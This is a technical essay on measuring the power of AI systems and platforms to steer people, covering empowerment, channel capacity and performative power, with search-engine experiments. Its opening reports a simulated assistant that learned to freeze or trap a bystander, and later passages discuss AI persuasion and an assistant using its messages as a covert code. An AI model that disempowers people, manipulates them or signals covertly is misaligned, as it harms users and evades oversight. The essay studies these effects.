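Giving the assistant more abilities did not always leave the bystander worse off, but when it could freeze her, the effect on her depended heavily on its objective. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant pursuing the user's goal froze the bystander because it treated her movements as interference. The assistant that maximised empowerment already modelled her as moving at random, so it gained less by freezing her.

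In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant learned to leave the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the measured loss to the bystander would be zero.

The researchers also trained the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result.

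### Power to get what one wants

Empowerment does not depend on what anyone wants. It also fails to detect persuasion, for the same reason that Turner's measure does. In the example of the two plans, the customer can sign up for either one no matter what the assistant has told her, so her empowerment is always one bit, even when a pitch has reduced her responsiveness to zero.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that includes goals. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, they estimate her *capability* $C_g$, the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. They then combine the capabilities into her individual power:

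$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has a power of $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability counts. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2, and their axioms require it to be greater than 1. The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, which can include their mistakes. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), modelled a person as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect calculation.

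In our example the possible goals are getting plan A and getting plan B. Ignoring the discount, the figures are:

| What the assistant does | Capability for A | Capability for B | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 | Power, ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.03 | −0.54 |
| Gives a balanced comparison | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Pitches A to everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.45 |
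| Pitches the unwanted plan | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.32 | −5.64 | −8.97 |

Unlike mutual information, this measure distinguishes the helpful comparison from the pitch for the unwanted plan. But the ranking depends on the exponent ζ. At ζ = 3, a customer who hears the pitch for A has more power than one whom the assistant leaves alone, because being very likely to get A if she wants it outweighs being unlikely to get B.

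*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how these measures are related. It defines *goal revelation* as the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that then happens. In the example, only her choice happens, so goal revelation equals the mutual information between preference and choice. The paper proves that goal revelation is never greater than empowerment and never less than a lower bound that rises with individual power. This lower bound applies when the goals are equally likely and mutually exclusive. For two such goals that a person attains 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, the same as the figure for the balanced comparison.

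Attaining goals guarantees revealing them, and revealing them guarantees empowerment, but empowerment guarantees neither. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this by comparing two assistants for a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One gives her seven switches unrelated to her goals and blocks the goals themselves. The other lets her reach whichever goal she has. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and about 3.7 bits with the useful assistant, so a system that maximised empowerment would give her the switches. Goal revelation is 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits with the useful assistant.

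Goal revelation can also fail as a measure of responsiveness. If an interface swaps two goals, so that pursuing either one now produces the other, an observer can still tell which goal the person had. In one example, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits after the swap, while her chance of getting what she wants falls from 90% to zero.

Even without such traps, the measures often give different results. The researchers simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 possible situations each, in which every outcome was a goal someone might have and no interface swapped the outcomes. The situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 57.8% of environments.

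They propose estimating a lower bound on goal revelation from a deployed system's logs. This requires knowing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the possible goals a typical episode satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. They intend the estimate for monitoring and warn against training on it. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* does propose a training target of this kind, which would reward an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens. Training would simulate people who behave in many different ways, but the post concedes that the real world would still differ from the simulations.

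### A true warning

An immediate objection to the blue-shoes test was that a true statement can also stop people's choices from following their preferences. A shop assistant who says that only blue shoes are in stock may be telling the truth, and every customer who buys will then buy blue. Or suppose people normally leave a building by the exit nearer their car, and someone truthfully announces that fire has blocked the east exit. Everyone now goes west, and the responsiveness of their choice of exit to where they parked falls from 1 to 0.

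One reply is that we varied the wrong preference. People wanted to get out alive more than they wanted a short walk to the car, and a firefighter who wanted to reach the fire would go east after hearing the same announcement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term *aliasing* for a related case, in which different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching people can reveal at most one bit about their goals, even if nobody has influenced them.

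This reply clears the true warning, but it also clears a false one, since people respond to both in the same way. To tell them apart, we need to look at what people could have got. If the shop has both red and blue shoes, and a customer would reliably have found the colour she wanted, the lie reduces her individual power from one bit to zero. If the shop has only blue shoes, her power is zero with or without the statement. This difference appears only when we compare each statement with what would have happened if the shop assistant had kept quiet.

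### Preferences that someone implanted

A system could also change what people want and then help them get it. Suppose an advertising campaign makes everyone who preferred plan B prefer plan A instead, and the assistant then gives an honest comparison. Nine people in ten pick A, the plan they now prefer. The difference in probability is still 0.8 if we work out what someone who preferred B would do. Mutual information drops to zero because everyone now has the same preference, but it would also be zero in a population that had always agreed.

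The measures of power don't solve this. Heitzig and Potham count possible goals because people's actual goals change and are hard to identify. Changing what a person wants therefore doesn't change her measured power. This usefully prevents a system from raising that measure simply by making her want something easier to get, but it also means the campaign would not affect it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that a person's goal is fixed before the interaction begins, so their calculation leaves out earlier influence.

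An analyst could instead measure responsiveness to the preferences people had *before* the campaign. The score is then zero, the same as for a pitch, because people who used to prefer B now pick A as often as everyone else. But someone who changed her mind after learning more about the plans would get the same score.

### When the person's own judgment is compromised

To apply the test to herself, a person has to imagine what she would have chosen if she had wanted something else. One reader of Armstrong's essay objected that a manipulator could interfere with this too, by leaving her unable to imagine the alternatives that would make her suspicious. The commenter who proposed the test answered that it was never meant to withstand an adversary with unlimited power to exploit it. They called it the best way they had found to think about manipulation, and clearer than intuition.

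An outside analyst doesn't have to ask her why she chose as she did, because the figures for the two plans come from comparing the choices of people with different preferences. The analyst does need a record of those preferences that the system hasn't influenced, and a view of which influences are objectionable. The same critic suspected that a manipulator could shift the social norms behind such views. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* goes further and argues that the ordinary distinction between guiding and manipulating people is incoherent, because it depends on mistaken intuitions about free will.

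Another reader suggested that the butler should tell Petrov what it knows about how breakfast will affect his decision. Petrov could then resist the effect if he didn't endorse it. The reader acknowledged that this would work less well the further the AI's understanding exceeded Petrov's.

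## Channel capacity: how many distinct choices a system can bring about

Responsiveness measures how strongly a person's choice depends on what she wants. Similar mathematics can measure how strongly her choice could depend on what an AI system tells her, by treating the system as the sender in a communication channel and her choice as the output.

The *capacity* of a channel is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its output can carry about its input. Capacity rises by one bit each time the number of choices a system can reliably bring about doubles. If the system's messages don't affect what the person chooses, the capacity is zero.

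### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Turner adapted to measure corrigibility, is a capacity of this kind. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a measure of control that would suit any agent, whatever its body or task. They were inspired partly by the board game Othello, where the number of moves open to a player is a good guide to her chances of winning. Counting actions is too crude in general, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. They therefore measured how much information an agent could pass from its actions to its own later observations.

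Suppose the agent takes a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n_t$, and then reads its sensors, $S_{t+n}$. Its empowerment is

$$\mathfrak E=\max_{p(a^n_t)} I\big(A^n_t;\,S_{t+n}\big),$$

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences.

In one of their simulations, an agent could make four moves on a grid and had a sensor with 16 possible readings, which showed the rough direction of a signal source. Near the source, the agent could produce all 16 readings, so its empowerment was 4 bits. When it started 20 cells away, it couldn't get to the other side of the source in time, so its empowerment was 2.81 bits, equivalent to seven readings.

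The definition leaves out effects that the agent can't perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, which adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any result. Similarly, an assistant that never learns what its customers bought has no empowerment over their purchases. But an outside analyst can replace the sensor reading with the customer's choice, because the definition works with any quantity that the actions affect.

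Researchers call the capacity from one agent to another *transfer empowerment*, and they disagree about where the channel should end. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a paper on hostile video game characters, ends it at what the other agent perceives. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) ends it at what the other agent does next. Steering power concerns this second kind of capacity. For example, a banner ad that can show any of 1,024 pictures has a capacity of 10 bits to the screen in front of a person, but it has no capacity to her choices if she always ignores banners.

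### The two plans again

Suppose the assistant from the example of the two plans can pitch either plan. If it pitches each of them half the time, half of all customers pick A. A customer who hears the pitch for A picks it with probability 0.9, and the distance between that result and the average, in bits, is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.53.$$

The pitch for B has the same distance, so the mutual information between pitch and choice is 0.53 bits. No other mix of the two pitches gives a higher value, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. If the assistant used its pitches as a code, it could send up to about 530 bits to someone who saw only what 1,000 customers bought.

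The next table gives the capacity for different sets of messages. The middle column shows the capacity when the analyst leaves the customer's preference out of the model. The last column shows the average of the capacities calculated separately for each kind of customer.

| Messages the assistant can send | Preference left out (bits) | Preference held fixed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, comparison | 0 | 0.05 |
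| Silence, pitch for A | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Pitch for A, pitch for B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All four | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The first row shows why preferences matter. The comparison moves customers who prefer A towards A and customers who prefer B away from A by the same amount, so the effects cancel when we mix the groups. Someone who saw only a choice from the mixed group would learn nothing about which message came before it. When we measure the groups separately, each effect is about 0.05 bits.

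Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, call the second calculation *contextual empowerment*. They show that its result is never lower than that of the version without context, because anyone who knows the context can ignore it. With both pitches available, the two versions give the same result, since the pitches work equally well on everyone.

Capacity also falls much faster than the size of the shift a system can cause. If the pitches were weaker and only 60% of customers took the plan they heard about, switching from one pitch to the other would move 20 customers in 100 instead of 80. The shift would fall to a quarter of its earlier size, while the capacity would fall to about an eighteenth, from 0.53 to 0.03 bits. A shift of 20 in 100 might still matter a great deal to a platform with millions of users, and the largest achievable shift in a population is a more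 useful measure in that case.

### Influence that runs both ways

In the example, the assistant speaks once and the customer then chooses. In a longer conversation, each reacts to the other, and mutual information doesn't show who is influencing whom. Suppose a customer mentions one of the two plans at random in each of ten rounds, and the assistant praises whichever she mentions. The mutual information between her words and the assistant's is 10 bits, even though the assistant has no influence on what she says.

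*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. For a sequence of signals $X$ from one side and $Y$ from the other, it is

$$I(X_{1:n}\to Y_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I\big(X_{1:i};\,Y_i\mid Y_{1:i-1}\big).$$

At each step, this counts the information that the $X$ signals so far provide about the next $Y$ signal, beyond what the earlier $Y$ signals already provided. The flows in the two directions add up to the total mutual information. In the conversation about plans, all 10 bits flow from the customer to the assistant.

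Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend directed information to any two stretches of an interaction. They use it to define *plasticity*, which is how far an agent is influenced by what it observes. If $O$ stands for its observations and $A$ for its actions, its plasticity relative to a set of environments $\mathcal E$ is

$$\mathfrak P=\max_{e\in\mathcal E} I(O\to A).$$

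Empowerment is the flow in the other direction, from actions to observations. In this framework, an agent and its environment are the same kind of object, because each receives and sends signals. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

The environment can be another agent. Abel and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob playing poker. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from, which gives Bob more to react to. His plasticity can therefore rise even though nothing about him has changed.

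For a customer talking to an assistant, this means that her plasticity towards it equals its empowerment over her. It also means that plasticity does not measure gullibility. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent's plasticity is zero in any deterministic environment, because the environment could not have behaved differently. A customer whose assistant always pitches plan A has zero plasticity in that pairing, even though the pitch works nine times in ten. Her maximum plasticity over assistants that mix the two pitches in any proportion is 0.53 bits, the same as the capacity.

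### The trade-off between plasticity and empowerment

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize its plasticity and its empowerment at the same time. Information flows from the agent's actions in one stretch of time to its observations in another, and from those observations back to those actions. The sum of the two flows can't exceed a ceiling that depends on how long the two stretches are and how many different signals each side can send. This is because the flows add up to the information that the actions and observations share, which can't be greater than the amount by which either varies.

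They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light, so the mouse can learn the most from the light but has no control over it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

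For a person and an AI system, this result means that if the person's reactions to the system's messages use the full capacity of the exchange, she cannot influence those messages. An extreme case would be an assistant that gives random instructions and a person who carries out every one.

But most conversations are probably far below the ceiling, where both quantities can rise together. Both can also be zero, if neither side responds to the other. The trade-off applies only within the same two stretches of time. A customer might spend the first half of a conversation telling the assistant what she needs and the second half following its advice, so that she has a lot of influence in the first half and a lot of plasticity in the second.

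The user's empowerment in this result is only her influence on what the assistant tells her. Someone who takes all her investment advice from an assistant may have no effect on the advice and still become rich and powerful by following it. High plasticity isn't necessarily bad for the user either, because an agent with too little plasticity can't adapt to what it learns.

The definition covers only behaviour, but Abel and colleagues suggest that the same mathematics could measure influence on an agent's policy or internal state, which for people could mean their beliefs or preferences. For example, an assistant might change what a customer thinks of plan B without changing what she buys that day.

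### Doing without an inaction baseline

The calculation of capacity treats silence like any other message. It compares each message's result with the average over the system's own options, so adding silence to the two pitches leaves the capacity at 0.53 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains assistants to increase people's influence over the future, describes this comparison geometrically. If we plot the result of each action as a point, empowerment is the distance from the average to the points furthest from it.

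Channel capacity can be calculated without deciding what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but it can produce strange results. Suppose an assistant can only ever pitch plan A. Its capacity is zero because it has just one message, yet 90% of customers pick A, compared with 50% if nobody had spoken to them. If we count switching the assistant off as one of its options, the capacity becomes 0.15 bits.

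The analyst therefore still has to decide which options to count as available to the system. An assistant trained never to make a pitch might have a capacity of 0.05 bits if we count only what it would say after training, or 0.53 bits if we include what it could say after someone removed the training.

Capacity also ignores what the system does. An assistant that could make either pitch has a capacity of 0.53 bits whether it always gives the honest comparison or always pitches A. Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted this property when they trained pairs of simulated agents to cooperate, so they rewarded the agents for being able to influence each other. If they had rewarded actual influence, the agents would have had a reason to keep varying their actions even after finding the best ones. The property is reasonable for a measure of steering power, which is a capability, but it means that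 capacity can't show whether a system has steered anyone.

Capacity also does not depend on what is at stake. Klyubin and colleagues consider it a great strength of empowerment that nobody has to assign a meaning to an agent's actions or observations. In their example, an animal lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that it can see. If evolution maximised empowerment, the animal would keep both its eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. Similarly, a system that can get someone to pick any of 16 phone wallpapers has a capacity of 4 bits, while a system that determines whether she agrees to an operation has a capacity of at most 1 bit.

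Finally, a trusted adviser gets the same score as a deceiver. If patients follow a doctor's recommendation nine times in ten, whichever of two treatments she recommends, her capacity is 0.53 bits, the same as the assistant's with its two pitches. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether a reaction is good, and they rely on a separate reward for success at the task. To tell the doctor from the assistant, an analyst would likewise need information from outside the channel, such as whether the advice was true or how the patients fared.

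### Estimating capacity from data

If a system has only a few possible messages, estimating its capacity is straightforward. Klyubin and colleagues describe how to do this for agents in general, by trying actions at random and recording what follows. For an assistant, this would be a trial in which each customer receives a randomly selected message and the researchers record what she chooses. To hold preferences fixed, they would also need to ask each customer about hers before the assistant spoke.

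A standard procedure, Blahut's algorithm, then finds the best mix of messages. For the four messages in the example, with preferences left out, it might start with an equal mix, which gives mutual information of 0.27 bits. It then gives more weight to the messages whose results are furthest from the average. Here those are the two pitches, whose combined share rises from 50% to 59%. After enough repetitions, silence and the comparison have almost no weight, and the mutual information approaches 0.53 bits.

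A language model can produce far too many messages for capacity to be estimated this way. If every customer received a different message, and some picked A and others B, each message would seem to determine the choice. The estimated capacity would then be a full bit, even if no customer had read their message.

Van der Heiden and colleagues use an approximation that can handle more options. They train a second model to predict the sender's action from the receiver's response. The better it predicts, the more information the response must carry about the action, and poor predictions can only make the estimate too low. In the example with two pitches, a model that correctly assigns 90% probability to the pitch matching the customer's choice gives an estimate of 0.53 bits, while one that assigns 80% gives 0.48 bits.

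They tested this only on simulated agents, and Klyubin and colleagues worked with simulations and a robot dog. Abel and colleagues mention research where empowerment helps explain how people explore a video game, but that research concerns people's own influence on the game. They leave efficient estimates of directed information to future work. None of these studies measured the channel capacity from an AI system to a person's choices.

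However, existing trials allow a rough calculation. In the quiz Liu and colleagues ran, we can treat the side Claude argued for as the input and whether the participant answered correctly as the output. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, the results give a capacity of about 0.11 bits. This probably underestimates what the model could do, because it pools people who knew the answer with people who didn't and includes only two of the many instructions the researchers could have given.

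## Performative power: how far a platform can move a population

A large shift in a population can look small when measured by channel capacity. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed measuring the shift itself. *Performative power* is the largest average change a platform can cause in its participants by changing its algorithm.

Performative power was designed with competition law in mind. An authority judging a firm's power usually defines the market first, then looks at prices and rivals. That is hard with a video site, which deals with viewers, video makers and advertisers at once. Measuring performative power requires only the causal effect of the algorithm on what people do. The name comes from *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that influence what they predict.

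### The definition and its ingredients

Let $U$ be the set of participants and $F$ the set of algorithms the firm could use. Each participant $u$ has some data $z(u)$ under the current algorithm, such as how long she watches videos of a certain kind, and would have data $z_f(u)$ under another algorithm $f$. Performative power is

$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\big].$$

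For each alternative algorithm, we work out how far each person's data would move and average the distances over everyone. The largest of these averages is $P$.

In the two-plan example, suppose the assistant's current policy is to stay silent and each person's data is her probability of picking plan A.

| New policy | Change if A suits her | Change if B suits her | Average change | Change in overall share picking A |
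|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced comparison | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pitch A to everyone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Pitch B to everyone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Pitch to each person the plan that doesn't suit her | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the assistant can choose only among the first three policies, its performative power is 0.4. The comparison scores 0.2 even though total sales of A stay the same. The formula measures each person's change before averaging, so opposite changes don't cancel.

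Performative power depends heavily on the **action set**. Adding the last policy in the table raises performative power to 0.6, while an analyst who allowed only the comparison would get 0.2.

Performative power also depends on which **population** is measured. Pitching A causes a change of 0.6 among people whom B suits, and pitching B causes the same change among people whom A suits. Each group is easier to move on its own than the two are together, because no single pitch is the strongest for both. If the population includes all customers and only one in ten ever talks to the assistant, the figure of 0.4 drops to 0.04. On a video site, the population could be the viewers or the people who make the videos, and the site may have much more power over one group than the other.

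The **distance** determines which changes count and how much. If we add up the changes in both plans' probabilities, every number in the table doubles. If we use people's actual choices instead of their probabilities, the expected distance for the pitch to everyone is the share of people who choose differently because of it. From the probabilities alone, we can only conclude that this share is between 0.4 and 0.6.

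The formula doesn't include time. Hardt and colleagues assume the firm deploys the new algorithm at one moment, and the analyst decides when to measure the result. If a pitch moved people by 0.4 on the day of the sale but cancellations then undid half of that effect, performative power measured a month later would be 0.2.

### What limits a platform's power

Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways a firm can improve its results. It can learn, by choosing the algorithm that does best on the data it already has, or steer, by choosing the algorithm that does best once people have reacted to it. A video site learns when it gets better at finding videos its viewers like. It might steer by recommending addictive videos because they make viewing more profitable.

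Performative power $P$ limits what steering can add. If moving a person's data by one unit changes the firm's loss by at most $L$, steering can reduce the firm's average loss by at most $4LP$ compared with learning alone. The 4 arises because every algorithm leaves people within $P$ of where they are now, so any two algorithms leave them within $2P$ of each other, and the proof uses that fact twice.

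For the assistant that earns 1 per sale of plan A, $L$ is 1 and the limit is 1.6, far above the 0.4 it gains over silence. The limit is more informative when power is small. An assistant with a performative power of 0.01 could gain at most 0.04 per customer from steering. An assistant paid a flat fee would gain nothing from steering, regardless of its power.

To study what gives a firm power, Hardt and colleagues used a simple model in which a firm accepts or rejects people, who can change themselves at some cost to be accepted. For example, video makers might adapt their videos so that a site will recommend them. Suppose a recommendation is worth $100 to a video maker, and she could get $60 elsewhere without extra effort. She will then spend up to $40 on adapting. If each unit of change costs her at least $1, no algorithm can move her more than 40 units. Two algorithms could move her up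 to 40 units in opposite directions, so the results could differ by up to 80 units, and the firm's performative power is at most 80. If the alternative were also worth $100, the firm's performative power would be zero.

A monopoly reaches this kind of limit only if it can treat people individually. A single pass mark has little effect on people who already meet it or who are too far below it to try. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person can push each of them as far as they are willing to go.

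Competition can remove the power altogether. In one version of the model, two firms offer the same service, and each considers only pass marks at which it wouldn't lose money. At equilibrium, both use the lowest such mark. A firm that set a higher mark would lose its participants to its rival and so change nobody's behaviour. This resembles a standard result in economics that two sellers of identical goods compete until neither has any power over the price.

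But people adapt to the pass mark that both firms use, so a market can shape behaviour even when no single firm has any performative power. Hardt and colleagues also show that if many firms with little power colluded, together they could have as much power as a monopoly.

### An experiment on search engines

Performative power is defined as the largest effect on people over all the algorithm changes available to a platform, so the measured effect of any one change is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues applied this to a 2015 study of search advertising, which found that moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, about 21% of the average click rate in the second slot.

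The reasoning assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person does. If it does, changing one person's page may have a different effect from changing everybody's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction* that showing that a firm has a lot of power requires applying its action to the whole population at once.

A European competition case gave researchers a reason to measure search results directly. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

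In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested milder versions of these changes without access to Google's algorithm. They built a Chrome extension, Powermeter, that hid each results page as it loaded, picked an arrangement at random, and then showed the page. The delay was about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. The extension only hid or reordered what was already on the page, and it recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

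A Google search showed either the normal page or one of six altered pages. Three of these swapped two of the top three unpaid results. One hid the shopping boxes, another hid those boxes and all the top adverts, and the last hid both and also swapped the first two results. Bing had only one altered page, which swapped the first two results. Repeating a search showed the same arrangement, so that nobody would notice results changing places.

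The researchers recruited 85 people through personal contacts and recorded 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. They excluded clicks from each participant's first four days, when the participant might still have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

| Google searches | Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the affected result lost |
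|---|---|---|
| All | First and second results swapped | 44% |
| All | First and third results swapped | More than half |
| All | Second and third results swapped | 39% |
| With a shopping box | Box added | 23% |
| With a shopping box | Box and adverts added | 44% |
| With a shopping box | Box added, first result moved down one place | 53% |
| With a shopping box | Box and adverts added, first result moved down one place | 66% |

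In the first row, the click rate of the result that normally comes first fell from 43% to 24%. The last four rows describe the first result and cover only the 3.2% of clicks that came from searches with a shopping box. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but the data included only about 600 searches.

Whichever result the extension placed first got the most clicks on average. Relevance still mattered, since Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than the second or third did when moved there. Swaps also had a larger effect in searches with more candidate results, perhaps because those results differed less in relevance. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues don't claim that the number of results caused the larger effect.

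Swapping the first and third results lowered the first result's click rate by 27 percentage points. If a person's data is whether she clicks on that result, Google's performative power over these participants is at least 0.27. The figure may be higher because Google could make bigger changes than the extension did. It may also be higher because the experiment compares average click rates. If a swap led some searchers to click on a result and others to avoid it, those effects would cancel in the average, as they do in the total sales after the balanced comparison.

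This bound covers only clicks leaving Google's results page. To show how it might apply in a competition case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive when the site is among the top two results. They assume Google could divert about 53% of these clicks, less than the 66% in the table because the effect on a second result is probably smaller. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

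The participants weren't a representative sample, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. The design also assumes that altering one search doesn't change how a person behaves in later ones, which is partly why the researchers kept their changes small. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because the search results had become noticeably worse.

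### Estimating steerability without an experiment

Outsiders can't always run experiments on a platform. Past records are easier to get, but a site recommends cooking videos to people who already watch them, so the records don't directly show how much the recommendations add to what people would have watched anyway. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing people who have the same history but received different recommendations. They can't make that comparison if the algorithm always recommends the same thing to people with the same history.

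Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, found conditions under which the records are enough. They define the *steerability of consumption* as the difference between average consumption under two platform actions $u$ and $u'$:

$$S_t(u,u')=\mathbb E\big[x_t\mid do(u_{t-1}:=u')\big]-\mathbb E\big[x_t\mid do(u_{t-1}:=u)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is what a person consumes at time $t$, and "do" means we set the platform's previous action ourselves instead of observing it. Because steerability is a difference between averages, it can miss changes that performative power would detect. For example, if $x_t$ records whether someone picks plan A, switching from silence to the balanced comparison has zero steerability.

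Their model has two equations:

$$x_t=f(x_{t-1})+g(u_{t-1})+\xi_t,\qquad u_t=h(x_t)+r(u_{t-1}).$$

In the first equation, this week's viewing depends on last week's viewing, last week's recommendations, and an outside influence $\xi_t$, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that makes people watch videos about cryptocurrency. In the second, the platform's recommendations depend on this week's viewing and last week's recommendations. The analyst wants to know the function $g$.

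Two people might watch the same amount of cryptocurrency content this week, although one watched far more last week because of the news. The algorithm still recommends more of it to her, because its recommendations partly carry over from week to week. The two have the same recent viewing but different recommendations, so any difference in what they watch next week is an effect of the recommendations.

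This works only under several assumptions:

- Viewing and recommendations depend directly only on the most recent period. The analyst can include longer-lasting habits in the description of that period.
- The influences on viewing add up, as in the equations, so a recommendation has the same effect whatever someone watched before.
- Outside shocks are independent of each other and of people's starting point, and occur in both of the two preceding periods. They must be able to push viewing in any direction and by any amount.
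- The platform reacts to viewing strongly and flexibly enough for these shocks to spread through its recommendations.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, with records of a single step, two shocks are enough but one is not enough in general. One shock can be enough if all the relationships are linear and the records cover at least two steps. They suggest that auditors look at periods just after unexpected news or economic upheavals.

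The estimator for the linear case first predicts both the recommendations and the next period's viewing from current viewing. It then checks whether more recommendations than predicted tend to be followed by more viewing than predicted.

The researchers tested part of the approach on avocado sales in the United States from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action. They sorted prices and sales into high and low. When they accounted for sales in one previous period, every sales history occurred with both high and low prices. With nine previous periods, 73 of the 145 histories never occurred with a high price, so the effect of a high price couldn't be calculated. This supports looking back only one period when that is realistic, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for a video site or a chatbot. An assistant that remembers a conversation from months ago could violate the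 first assumption unless the analyst includes that memory in the model.

### AI-written answers and chatbots

Google now places AI Overviews, summaries written by a version of its Gemini model, on many results pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The overviews may not explain the whole difference, because Google doesn't show them at random. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing them.

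Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with another Chrome extension. In a field experiment, they observed 1,065 participants in the United States for up to two weeks each. Some saw Google as usual, while for others the extension removed the overviews and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap.

Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw them made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid results, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews the extension removed. Searches without any click were 33% more common when overviews appeared. Clicks on adverts, the number of searches and people's satisfaction with their searches didn't change. Agarwal and Sen later revised the fall in clicks from 38% to 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click from 33% to 34.5%.

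These results imply a lower bound on Google's performative power of about 0.23 clicks per search where an overview would appear, or about 0.1 per search overall. Because each person kept the same version of Google throughout, the figures include the effects of any habits people formed from one search to the next, whereas Powermeter's design assumes no such habits form. They don't include longer-term effects, such as websites publishing less because they have fewer visitors. They also measure only where people click, not whether the summaries change what readers believe.

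A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Those who stayed in the study clicked through to websites much less often than the group with ordinary Google. But many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the change, so the difference may partly reflect who remained.

Chatbots may have more power over purchases than the order of search results does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. According to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council, 22.4% chose a sponsored book when a search page listed them near the top, and 61.2% did when a chatbot promoted them. For a shop that currently uses the search page, the difference suggests a performative power of at least 0.39 over whether such customers pick a sponsored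 book. Part of the increase could come from the switch to chat rather than the persuasion.

### Power and harm

Hardt and colleagues present performative power as a way to find cases that deserve further investigation, because it indicates a potential for harm. In their model of acceptance and rejection they can relate power closely to harm, but they think that in general getting from one to the other takes further argument. Performative power is a distance, so it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad for people. Switching from silence to the balanced comparison gets more people the right plan, and switching back gets fewer people the right plan, but both switches score 0.2.

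They also leave open which population, actions and data to use in a given market. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that this choice requires detailed knowledge of the platform, and that how such measurements fit into existing law is unsettled. Agarwal and Sen say that their experiment doesn't establish a breach of competition law.

### The current algorithm as the baseline

Performative power measures how far a platform could move people from how they behave under its current algorithm, which may already steer them heavily. In the example of the two plans, suppose the assistant can stay silent, give the comparison, or pitch either plan to everyone. Its performative power then depends on which of these it is already doing.

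| Current policy | Performative power | Policy that moves people furthest |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.4 | Pitching either plan |
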